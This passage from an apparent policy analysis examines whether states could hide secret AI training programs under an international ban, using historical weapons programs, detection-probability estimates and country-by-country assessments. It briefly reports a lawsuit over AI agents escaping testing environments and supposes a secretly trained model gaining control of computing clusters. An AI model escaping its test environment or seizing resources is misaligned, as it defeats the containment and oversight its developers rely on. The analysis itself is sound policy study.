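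In a closed state, the promised protection may do little to protect informants, because the government that is supposed to prevent retaliation is the one they are accusing. It can hold the passports of key staff and keep their families at home when they travel. The MIRI draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. A researcher who knows about a secret program is unlikely to describe it with an official from that government in the room. Interviews abroad, with the researcher's family already out of the country, would be far more useful, but the state would be least willing to allow them for the people who know the most.

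Staff in democracies face milder versions of the same obstacles. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that American laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. But an engineer in a democracy can usually find a lawyer, speak to a journalist or leave the country.

### How long earlier programs stayed hidden

States have run secret weapons programs for decades, and the way outsiders learned of them gives some idea of how well human sources work.

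| Program | Start | Discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | By Moscow, almost from the start; by the public, August 1945 | Soviet spies; then the American announcement after Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons program | 1973, in its expanded form | Suspicion from 1979; scale known in 1989 | An anthrax leak, then a defector |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group |
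| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | September 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | March 2007 | Photographs from a Syrian official's computer |

The United States hid the Manhattan Project from its enemies but not from the Soviet Union, its ally. Captured German physicists were astonished to hear about Hiroshima. The Soviets had learned of Britain's plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941, before the Manhattan Project formally began, and later had several sources inside the American program. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who helped design the bomb at Los Alamos and passed the design to the Soviets out of conviction. Dividing up the work kept most of the project's 130,000 employees from knowing what they were building, but Fuchs had to understand the bomb to do his job.

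The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program just after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the matter for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how big it was. By then the expanded program had been running for 16 years and employed tens of thousands of people. It shows how long a large workforce can keep a secret under a treaty without inspections.

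Iran's sites stayed secret for a much shorter time. An exiled opposition group announced the location of Natanz in August 2002, about a year after construction began, and American intelligence may already have known about it. Western agencies watched Fordow, a site inside a mountain near Qom, for some time before Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. Iran had written to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a few days earlier, apparently because it had realized that the site was no longer secret. But the enrichment program as a whole had begun in the mid-1980s and escaped public exposure for about 17 years, until the opposition group revealed Natanz, its largest part.

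Syria hid its reactor at Al Kibar by telling very few officials about it and by leaving the site without obvious defenses, which would have drawn attention. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied the contents of a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and found photographs taken inside the building. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it had started up. One careless official who took the plans abroad could expose a secret AI program in the same way.

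Human sources or stolen data settled the question in most of these cases, often after other evidence had raised suspicions for years. But the sources varied widely, and a treaty could have arranged for few of them. Nobody could have planned, for example, for Pasechnik to change his mind in Paris or for a Syrian official to leave a computer unattended.

### Programs nobody found

The table contains only programs that came to light, so it makes discovery look more certain than it is. If two comparable programs stayed hidden for good, outsiders found five out of seven, and if ten did, outsiders found only one in three. *I'm Sorry Dave* describes the same problem with spies inside organizations. The best spies may never be found, and organizations underestimate how many there are because they take a lack of evidence to mean there is nothing to find.

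A few secret nuclear programs became fully known only after the government disclosed them or lost a war. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a program since the 1970s but had not confirmed the bombs. Iraq ran a large effort to enrich uranium in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. Inspectors learned the true size of the effort only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

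Another bias makes the programs look better hidden than they were. Governments often keep quiet about what they know to protect a source or plan a response, so the public date of discovery can be years after the real one. Fordow is the clearest example in the table. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States likewise pressed Moscow in private instead of announcing what he had told them. Historians may eventually correct some of these dates, but programs that nobody ever found will still not be counted.

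### How AI differs from weapons programs

A nuclear program has to get uranium or plutonium, and both leave traces that are very hard to remove. After the bombing of Al Kibar, Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building, yet IAEA inspectors who visited in 2008 still found particles of processed uranium. A training run leaves no such traces, so once the state has moved the chips and wiped the drives, inspectors cannot tell what the empty building was used for. Witnesses and copied records therefore matter more for AI, because they may be the only evidence left.

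AI chips are also less suspicious than nuclear equipment. Few people have an innocent reason to own a uranium centrifuge, but hospitals, banks and film studios can all use AI chips. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. But a biological program can be much smaller. Satellites can look for a frontier cluster's heat and utilities can look for its power demand, while a dangerous pathogen can be kept in a freezer.

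An accident could expose a secret AI program, as the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. A model might escape its test environment and act on computers elsewhere, where foreign investigators could study what it did. This already happens to companies trying to prevent it. According to EconoTimes, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. A secret program could keep its model off the internet, but it would probably have less outside help in finding faults.

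A trained model is also much easier to steal than a bomb, because anyone who copies its parameters has the model, whereas a spy who copies bomb plans still needs uranium and a factory. A defector from an AI program is therefore unusually valuable, since the evidence can fit on a drive and other governments can test it themselves. However, a country that discovers the banned model this way could also end up with a copy of it.

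Speed may be the largest difference. Of the five programs in the table, all but Natanz took about three years or more to become public or to be confirmed by the governments most worried about them. A state that converted a factory could pass a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 14 months with 100,000 H100s, which is roughly how long Natanz stayed secret before the opposition group named it. Under MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish in three days. Pasechnik's information was still useful after 16 years because the weapons program was still running, but an engineer who waited a week to report the three-day run would be too late to stop it.

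## The odds of staying hidden and how far the program would get

A secret program that needs three days to pass the agreed limit is much more likely to stay hidden than one that needs ten years. The other parties would search for the program as long as it ran, using chip records, satellites, power data, intercepted messages and informants. Each method might have only a small chance of finding it in any one year, but it could be hard to evade all of them for long.

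### Combining the signals

Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first method exposes the program in a given year, $p_2$ the chance for the second, and so on up to $p_n$. The program has to escape every method in every year. If the methods work independently of one another, then

$$\text{chance of staying hidden for } t \text{ years} = \left[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)\right]^t$$

Nobody has measured the chances of detection, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. The program runs a cluster of 100,000 H100s in a disguised factory, and it counts as exposed once another government is confident that it exists. The assumed yearly chance of exposure is 10% from chip records, 5% from satellites, 5% from power and supplier records, 10% from interception and hacking, and 15% from informants. The chance of escaping all five for a year is $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85$,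 or 62%. The chance of lasting five years is only 9%, even though no single method has more than a 15% chance of exposing the program in a given year.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the detection methods work independently. One security service protects the whole program, and if it is good at its job, every method is less likely to work. For example, a convincing cover story for the factory explains both the cooling towers in the satellite images and the electricity bill.

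Suppose that half of all secret programs are careful and half are careless. Each method is a fifth as likely as assumed above to detect a careful program, and 1.8 times as likely to detect a careless one. Each method's average chance of detection is unchanged, but the methods now tend to succeed or fail together.

| Years | Hidden, if signals are independent | Hidden, if signals are correlated |
|---|---|---|
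| 1 | 62% | 66% |
| 3 | 24% | 41% |
| 5 | 9% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 20% |

The correlation hardly matters over one year, but over ten years it raises the chance of staying hidden from almost zero to one in five. This is because the other parties catch most careless programs early, and the ones still hidden after that are nearly all careful. In the correlated example, the chance of exposing a program falls from 34% in the first year to about 10% in the sixth, even though the other parties search just as hard.

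The example also leaves out that searchers can use a clue from one method to decide where to point the others, which improves their odds. The yearly chances of detection would also vary. They would probably be highest while builders were fitting out the site, and might jump again when the state began to use the model.

### Suspicion, attribution and proof

A government usually has to judge several weak clues about a site together. Suppose a satellite search has produced a list of suspect buildings, of which 1 in 334 is a real site, as in the earlier example with a 1% false-alarm rate. The odds that any one building is real are 1 to 333. The government then learns that one of the buildings gives off heat steadily day and night, that AI engineers have reportedly moved to the town, and that someone has reported a delivery of server racks. If each clue is ten times as likely at a real site as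 at an innocent one, and the clues are independent, the odds become 1,000 to 333, or a 75% chance that the site is real.

If both reports came from the same informant, though, they may count as only one clue, which would make the odds 100 to 333, a 23% chance.

Better technology may not make such clues easier to judge. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but will also create so much disinformation and noise that human sources will matter more. A state could use AI to plant convincing signs of secret clusters at a dozen innocent factories.

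A 75% chance that the site holds a banned project is a good reason to ask for an inspection. To attribute the project to the state with confidence, the other government has to be sure both that it exists and that the state is behind it, since the state could blame a company acting on its own. A spy inside the program might make the government sure of both without giving it any evidence it could show to anyone else.

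Proof has to persuade countries that don't already trust the accuser. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, which were persuasive because the sites were recognizable. A photograph of a server hall would not show how many operations the chips had performed. The training records would, but publishing them could expose the engineer who copied them, and the accused state could call them forgeries. In the correlated example, a program has a 68% chance of exposure within five years. If half of all exposures led to proof, the chance that the state would face evidence it could not plausibly deny would be only 34%.

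### Finding a violation in time

Arms controllers don't usually demand that verification catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave the standard American definition in the 1980s: verification is effective if it can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Verification might meet that standard even if it missed a few undeclared missiles, as long as it could detect a thousand in time.

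Nuclear safeguards apply a similar standard to civilian material. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core task as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For plutonium, a significant quantity is eight kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need. The IAEA aims to notice missing separated plutonium within a month because a state could turn it into a weapon in about that time.

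An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of chips in the same way, but the time limit would depend heavily on the ceiling. At the yearly rates assumed above, the chance of exposing a program during a three-day run past MIRI's ceiling is less than half a percent, so the other parties would have to find the chips before the run began.

A higher ceiling gives the other parties a better chance of stopping the state, though not a very good one. Converting a factory and passing $10^{27}$ FLOP with 100,000 H100s would take about 14 months. If the other parties needed four months to confirm a discovery and act on it, they would have to discover the project within the first ten months. They would have a 33% chance of doing so if the signals were independent and 30% if they were correlated. So even with five methods of detection, the state would get its model about two times in three. If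 the model were only the first step in a longer program, the other parties would have more time to find it.

Daley's test for any monitoring scheme includes whether detection would come "soon enough to be useful." He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Otherwise they would have to decide during a crisis whether a run 5% over the ceiling was a technicality or the start of something worse.

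### Proving that there is no program

If a government starts with a 20% suspicion that its rival is cheating and finds nothing in five years of searching, it should lower that suspicion to about 2% if the signals are independent, or 7% if they are correlated. A government that started at 50% would still be at 8% or 24%. Finding nothing is evidence that the rival isn't cheating, but how reassuring it is depends on how suspicious the government was to begin with and how well it thinks the rival can hide.

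Panda warns against letting worst-case thinking drive verification. The worse the possible consequences, the harder it is for a government to dismiss an unlikely scenario, which is why fear of a Soviet first strike never disappeared from American nuclear planning. With AI, a government could assume that its rival held every untraced chip in one secret cluster, and no realistic inspection system could satisfy a government that assumed this.

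More monitoring might not be enough. Daley argues that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in AI. Better analysis detects more violations, but it also reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The host then limits access to protect them, which leaves some doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand more access. A search that is likely to succeed can therefore be politically worse than a weaker one if the host won't tolerate it.

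### The secret program in *AI 2040*

How far a hidden program would get is even less certain than whether it would stay hidden. The most detailed public attempt to work this out is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal without predicting that it will happen, but it does present the deal's effects as predictions.

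In one branch of the story, China runs a secret program with about 500,000 H100e. AI Futures Project compares this with roughly 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research and development. The secret program therefore has 0.25% of the world's AI compute. If it uses every chip for research, it has 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else combined.

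The 500,000 figure is an assumption for that branch of the story. The project's median estimate of what China could divert was higher, at about 1.5 million H100e when the scenario came out, before any allowance for later detection. That is 0.75% of the world's stock, near the middle of the 0.1% to 1.4% range given earlier, and a program of that size would have 1/67 of the research compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports, from the same analysis, that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, slightly more than the top of the diversion range. Some of those chips would presumably belong to ordinary owners, so 3 million is better read as an upper limit on a secret program's size than as an estimate of it.

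One reader worked out that, in this branch, the secret program would not surpass the top human experts until about 2043 or reach superintelligence until about 2044. In the scenario's unrestricted race, superintelligence arrives in 2031. Since the pause takes full effect in early 2030, the secret program would need about 14 years to do what open developers would have done in about one. The reader couldn't see why it would take so long, especially as China would start with models close to the goal and could read nearly everyone else's research.

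AI Futures Project did not dispute the reader's dates. It replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret program would have far less of it. It added that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without exposing private data would make the other parties very confident that no secret program existed. Even without those inventions, it thought a program that size would very likely be discovered, though it was less sure of this.

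The assumed rates from the first example support the same conclusion, but less strongly. A program that had to stay hidden for 14 years would have about a 0.1% chance of doing so if the signals were independent. If they were correlated, the chance would be 14%, which is hard to ignore when the goal is superintelligence.

### Whether fewer chips mean slower progress

The reader's dates imply that a program with 1/200 of the research compute would take about 14 years to do one year's work, rather than the 200 years it would take if progress were proportional to compute. Fourteen is close to the square root of 200, so the branch behaves roughly as if a hundredfold cut in compute slowed research tenfold. This is only a rough fit to two dates, which also depend on other things in the scenario, such as published research.

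The table shows how much this relationship affects the time the secret program would need to match one year of open research, assuming open research uses 100 million H100e.

| Hidden H100e | Progress proportional to compute | Progress follows the square root | Progress follows the fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 years | 32 years | 6 years |
| 500,000 | 200 years | 14 years | 4 years |
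| 1.5 million | 67 years | 8 years | 3 years |

Strict proportionality is doubtful. Open research compute is split among many developers who repeat one another's experiments, and none of them has 100 million chips. Actual AI competition also differs sharply from the proportional column. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

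But those laboratories were following more advanced developers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the small gap shows how easy it is to copy a leader, and is much weaker evidence of how fast a developer with few chips could overtake everyone else. A secret program could copy permitted models up to the agreed limit. Above that limit, it would have no better model to copy, and the shortage of chips would matter more.

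### What published research gives away

Better algorithms let a secret program do more with the chips it has. RAND also estimates that algorithms improve nearly threefold a year, and it warns that a rival could save years of work if such methods were stolen or leaked.

A hidden program with 500,000 H100e would need methods 200 times as efficient to match what 100 million H100e could have done when the agreement began. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the program would have those methods in just under five years. If restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.4-fold a year, the pace implied by MIRI's guess about the top 500 researchers, it would take almost 16 years. Slowing research for everyone is therefore one of the most effective ways to slow a hidden program.

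This makes it odd that *AI 2040* would require developers to publish their research. AI Futures Project accepts that methods would leak but relies on two things to limit the damage: companies that must share their discoveries have less reason to fund research, and the deal lets AI advance mainly through larger clusters, which a secret program can't copy from a paper. Critics answered that companies still benefit from being first with a method, even if rivals read about it soon afterwards. One commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

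Regulators would have trouble stopping the development of new AI methods through chip controls alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations took less computing speed than 16 H100s to develop and test. About two-thirds also used less than $10^{22}$ FLOP in experiments. On those figures, MIRI's proposed chip controls would block only around a third of new methods. The others might still need a large run to confirm that they worked at scale, and a secret program would have to use its own chips for that.

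Published methods help the secret program reach a fixed level of ability sooner, but they don't close the gap with the monitored projects, which can use the same methods on far more chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's authors believe that a program on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. That seems right as long as the monitored projects keep advancing and progress depends on scale.

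It could fail if someone found a method so efficient that scale hardly mattered. One participant in the discussion pointed out that both governments could then run many superintelligent AIs on hidden chips, each without the other knowing. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected more generally that its projections assume today's approach to computing will last. Neither estimated how likely such a change is, but it would invalidate every figure in the table.

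### A small cluster when everyone else has stopped

A secret program that can't keep pace with monitored projects might still pull ahead if those projects stopped. AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little geopolitical advantage while large monitored projects continue, but might bring a lot under a full shutdown. In its example, negotiations over restarting AI development drag on until 2040, by which time the secret program has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030. The program is then a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence perhaps a few years after that.

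Chip failures would cancel some of this gain. If 10% failed each year, about 35,000 of the 100,000 would be left after ten years. With the improved methods, those could do as much work as 350,000 to 3.5 million chips could at the start. A critic who favored dismantling the whole chip industry thought most chips would break after about five years of use. That would hurt the program much more unless it kept a large reserve in storage.

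The same critic thought a full halt would be safer, because in a world without advanced chips or robots, even a very capable model would need years of conspicuous construction before it could do much. Under *AI 2040*'s plan, a superior model trained in secret might gain control of a few percent of the giant legal clusters, along with existing robots and drones. Larsen reports a related worry from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks the plan piles up "dry tinder", meaning chips that developers could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

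A full halt makes a hidden cluster more valuable because nobody else is advancing, but it leaves the cluster's owner fewer resources to take over. If monitored growth continues instead, the cluster is less valuable at first, but the resources a superior model could use keep growing. AI Futures Project, which has modeled both AI progress and secret sites, says it isn't obvious which effect of a shutdown would be larger.

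### After the chips have disappeared

A secret program might still be caught after its chips have been diverted. The reader who questioned *AI 2040*'s dates concluded that the pause would use up America's lead. AI Futures Project replied that this followed only if nobody could find the program once it was running.

That reply is reasonable, because a running cluster needs power, repairs and staff every year, while a diversion may be over in months. The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought espionage had a more than 70% chance of uncovering a secret program, and expected the other powers to respond by force. In the correlated example, the chance of exposure passes 70% between five and ten years. But both figures are guesses, and some past programs stayed secret for longer.

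The best evidence also changes over time. Sales records and shipping documents are most useful just after a diversion, while buyers and sellers can still explain where the chips went. Years later, a spy or a defector is more likely to know something useful. *AI 2040*'s confidence by 2040 depends partly on lie detectors much better than today's, and on governments agreeing to use them on the right people. Without those detectors, the case for eventual discovery depends mostly on the program lasting a long time.

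### What using the model would reveal

A state has to use a finished model to gain any advantage from it, and using it creates new evidence. Industrial use would be the most conspicuous. If a state began building robots, chip factories and drones much faster than its known technology allowed, other countries would notice the buildings and the products. The critic in the *AI 2040* discussion thought such a buildup would expose a secret program in a world without advanced robotics.

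A state would reveal less if it used the model quietly for weapons design, intelligence analysis or cyberattacks, and credited the results to its scientists and hackers. Permitted AI would also provide some cover, since outsiders would have to show that no legal model could have done the work. That would be hard if legal models were already very capable, and easier if the limit were low.

Britain faced a similar problem in the Second World War after it learned to read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. If Britain had acted on every message, Germany would have realized that its cipher had been broken. Before attacking some of the supply convoys revealed in the messages, the British sent reconnaissance aircraft for the enemy to see, so that the aircraft would seem to have found the convoys. Germany kept using Enigma until the end of the war.

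A state could protect a secret model in the same way, by using it only when it could arrange another explanation for the results. This would reduce what the state gained, and the people who made up the explanations would have to know the secret. But the Enigma case shows that a decisive advantage can go unnoticed. A model that only helped its owner win negotiations or break into networks might stay hidden for years.

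### Imitating the secret program

If other governments can't find a secret program, they might try to learn what it could achieve. Under one proposal, the international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they expected a secret program to have. The project's researchers would try to make progress, and the authorities would use the results to judge how worried to be.

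A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has mixed feelings about this idea, which sometimes sounds like proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff" and sometimes resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network. The researcher's main doubt is about safety, because if international oversight could make the development of superintelligence safe, the world could develop it under that oversight and wouldn't need a ban. But if a ban lasted decades, governments would know less each year about what a hidden program might have done. The researcher takes no firm position and would leave the decision to negotiators.

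The authorities would also have to decide how many chips to give the shadow project, and MIRI's guess at the number of unmonitored chips ranges from 10,000 to 500,000 H100e. A project with 10,000 could lead them to underestimate a secret program, while one with 500,000 might get further than any real secret program and so create the danger it was supposed to measure. Its discoveries would also be useful to a violator, so the authorities would have to guard them at least as well as a state guards a secret program.

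A more cautious version of the experiment could stop at a fixed level of ability, or run several small projects and extrapolate. Nobody has good data on how a small, isolated team compares with the open industry, so this would help with the disagreement over how progress depends on compute, although it could not show whether a secret program existed.

### Starting after AI can do the research

Nearly all these estimates get worse if governments wait until AI does most AI research, which is one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon. Verification can now concentrate on a small number of human experts. Once AI models can do the experts' work, anyone with a copy of the models and enough chips can do the research without them. MIRI doesn't know how soon that will happen.

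Even a modest cluster could run agents for many researchers. If one researcher's agents use at most about 40 H100s, as OpenAI's usage figures implied, half of a 100,000-chip cluster could support the agents of 1,250 researchers, leaving the other half for experiments. If the agents needed no people to direct them, the state could have a large research effort without researchers who might be bribed or whose absence from conferences might be noticed.

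If fewer people knew about the program, informants would be less likely to expose it. In the example with independent signals, cutting the assumed yearly chance of exposure by informants from 15% to 5% raises the odds of staying hidden for five years from 9% to 16%. Faster research would matter more. If AI researchers cut the time to superintelligence from 14 years to three, the odds of staying hidden to the end would rise from about 0.1% to 24% with independent signals, and from 14% to 41% with correlated ones.

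*AI 2040* begins its deal about a year before AI can fully automate the coding work at an AI company, and says an earlier start would be better. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, a deal signed in 2029, as the scenario assumes, would already be late.

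## Which states could try

A state needs skilled people as well as chips and power to run a secret program, though AI agents may eventually do most of the research. Few states have all three. Six tests help narrow the list. They assume a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP and a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could pass that ceiling in 290 days.

1. *Uncounted chips.* Could the state keep the equivalent of 100,000 H100s out of the inspectors' count?
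2. *Spare power.* Could it supply 170 to 210 MW for most of a year without building a conspicuous new power station?
3. *Skilled people.* Does it have 100 to 200 people who can train a large model, and could it move them without anyone noticing?
4. *Control over information.* Could it stop staff, suppliers, journalists and courts from exposing the program?
5. *Secret sites and budgets.* Does it already have guarded sites, and could it spend more than $4 billion without explaining why?
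6. *Motive.* Would its government expect to gain enough to risk discovery?

| State | Chips | Power | People | Information | Sites and budgets | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| China | Fair | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Russia | Weak | Strong | Fair | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Gulf states | Fair | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
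| Israel | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| United Kingdom | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| France | Weak | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| India | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Japan | Fair | Weak | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| South Korea | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| North Korea | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |

These ratings are judgments. Adding up a row would be misleading, because a state without chips can't make up for it with excellent secrecy.

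### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (20 million H100e), of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A chart in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), gives the United States about 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15%, the European Union under 5% and everyone else 5%. Applied to 20 million H100e, those shares come to 15 million for the United States, 3 million for China and about 1 million for everyone else. Epoch AI's figures give about 2 million for China, so a range of 2 to 3 million seems reasonable for China.

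Other counts support the figure for the American share. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

Figures for smaller countries are much less reliable. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a vendor's ranking, gives national totals, but they add up to 79 million H100e, about four times the total for all chips sold by the end of 2025. The ranking probably includes sites that developers have only announced.

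| Country | Estimate from shares, end of 2025 (H100e) | TRG Datacenters' total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 million | 39.7 million |
| China | 2–3 million | 400,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | Part of the remaining 1 million | 23.1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | Part of the remaining 1 million | 7.2 million |
| South Korea | Part of the remaining 1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | Part of the EU's share, under 1 million | 2.4 million |
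| India | Part of the remaining 1 million | 1.2 million |
| United Kingdom | Part of the remaining 1 million | 120,000 |

The vendor's figure for China is clearly too low. Its figure for the Emirates is 23 times what the bank's shares leave for most of the world combined. The right-hand column is a rough guide to where developers want to build. Russia, Israel, Japan and North Korea are not in the column's top ten.

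### The United States

A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would need only 0.7% of American chips. But private companies own nearly all of them, so the government would have to buy some through a front or persuade a company to give some up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, so Google could supply the whole cluster from 2% of its stock. Its accountants and data center managers would notice that the chips were missing, and some of them would have to know the reason.

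Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an open national effort could gather 27 million H100e and train a model with $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, over a hundred times the highest proposed ceiling. A secret program 1/270 of that size could still break the agreement.

The United States could afford a secret training run. Congress gave the intelligence agencies about $106 billion for fiscal 2024, and the public sees almost nothing of how they spend it. The agencies also have guarded buildings, such as the National Security Agency's data center in Utah, which has a power supply of about 65 MW, enough for 30,000 to 40,000 H100s. But journalists had reported that center's location, purpose and power demand before it opened, so a foreign inspector would at least know to ask about it.

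A treaty might not get inspectors into classified sites. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Frontiers article on inspections, one reader objected that such sites wouldn't be "visible" to inspectors and that the security establishment would resist giving up control. Another replied that governments could count chips to make sure none had gone to these sites, or punish a country that refused access.

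The United States would have the most trouble keeping people quiet. The best developers work for private companies, change jobs often and can hire lawyers. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a forecasting workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a median 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. A secret program would therefore probably have to recruit from companies, whose remaining staff would notice who had left. Electricity supply is a smaller problem, although Carnegie finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit American construction.

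China would also be watching. Harris and Harris point out that American data centers depend on important components made in Chinese factories, and that an adversary could tamper with many of them. A classified site could avoid Chinese components, but buying every part from trusted suppliers would take time and could itself attract attention.

### China

In China, 100,000 H100e is 3% to 5% of the national stock, a much larger share than in the United States, and foreign companies and governments have spent years studying where China's chips come from. But the Chinese government has more ways to keep chips out of the count. It could combine smuggled chips with undeclared output from Chinese factories, or take chips from companies that would find it hard to refuse. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private business.

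The same report counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. If a secret program took 150 people evenly from seven companies, each would lose about 21. That might look like ordinary turnover, especially if some recruits kept their public jobs. Harris and Harris, who want America to stay ahead, also say China has the talent, energy and, for now, the chips to compete.

China could easily supply the power, since the cluster would use less than 0.02% of the country's electricity. The state controls the utilities, can convert an industrial building quickly and doesn't have to win a local vote or publish a permit. It could pay for the program through military or state-company budgets that outsiders see only in outline.

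China's largest advantage is its control of information. A worried engineer has no independent newspaper or court to turn to, and foreign spies would find it hard to get close to the project.

On the other hand, outsiders are already looking for a Chinese program. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the military complex southwest of the capital could hide a large data center, though its author found no sign of one. The argument depends partly on the belief that training needs one massive site. Splitting 100,000 chips among ten medium-sized sites would be a more plausible way to hide them. Still, any unexplained compound in China now attracts such suspicion, while few outside analysts search American military bases for banned AI projects.

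China could probably hide a program of this size better than the United States could. If the program needed a million H100e, the United States could probably hide it better, because that is 7% of the American stock but a third to a half of China's.

### Whether a national build-out is good cover

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning body, is leading the work. Under the plan, China Mobile and China Telecom, both state companies, would run most of the sites and connect them into one network by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. These details could still change.

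Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025. It also calls the sum small, at about $60 billion a year compared with the $760 billion of capital spending that the largest American cloud companies plan for 2026. The real gap is narrower, because building costs less in China and, according to Bloomberg, the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

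China could still hide a secret program in a budget of that size. Servers for 100,000 H100s cost about $4 billion, or 1.4% of the plan. Orders for transformers, chillers and optical cables would look normal, as would engineers moving to inland provinces. China also wants to tie the power grid into the project, which could raise the total to 5 trillion yuan and provide an innocent explanation for many new substations. The network could also help with distributed training, since the state would already have fast links between sites.

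The preference for Chinese chips also matters because when a data center buys from Huawei, both its own records and the seller's are in China. If it buys from Nvidia, inspectors can check its declaration against the seller's records abroad.

But the build-out hides purchases better than it hides buildings. Once an agreement requires each country to list its data centers, an analyst only has to find one that isn't on the list. The state would have to disguise a secret cluster as something else, or declare it and lie about the work inside. So the build-out is most useful before an agreement, when the state could order more equipment than it needs and send some of it elsewhere. Afterwards, inspectors could compare the orders with the equipment they found.

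The American build-out offers similar cover on a larger scale, since the same $4 billion is about 0.5% of one year's spending by the companies in Trivium's comparison. But those companies report to shareholders and suppliers outside the government's control, whereas the Chinese network would mostly belong to state-controlled companies.

### The other candidates

The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Britain and France can no longer compete at the frontier, leaving only the United States and China. Poleg's data dashboard, which draws on Epoch AI's list of notable models, shows those two countries accounting for nearly all frontier training compute. But exceeding the limit takes fewer resources than leading the field, and several other countries could afford 100,000 H100s.

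**Russia** has closed military towns, plenty of gas and nuclear power, and a security service used to protecting secret programs. But it lacks chips. Western sanctions have made it depend on intermediaries for advanced hardware since 2022, and it has no domestic factory that could fill the gap. Many of its AI researchers have also left.

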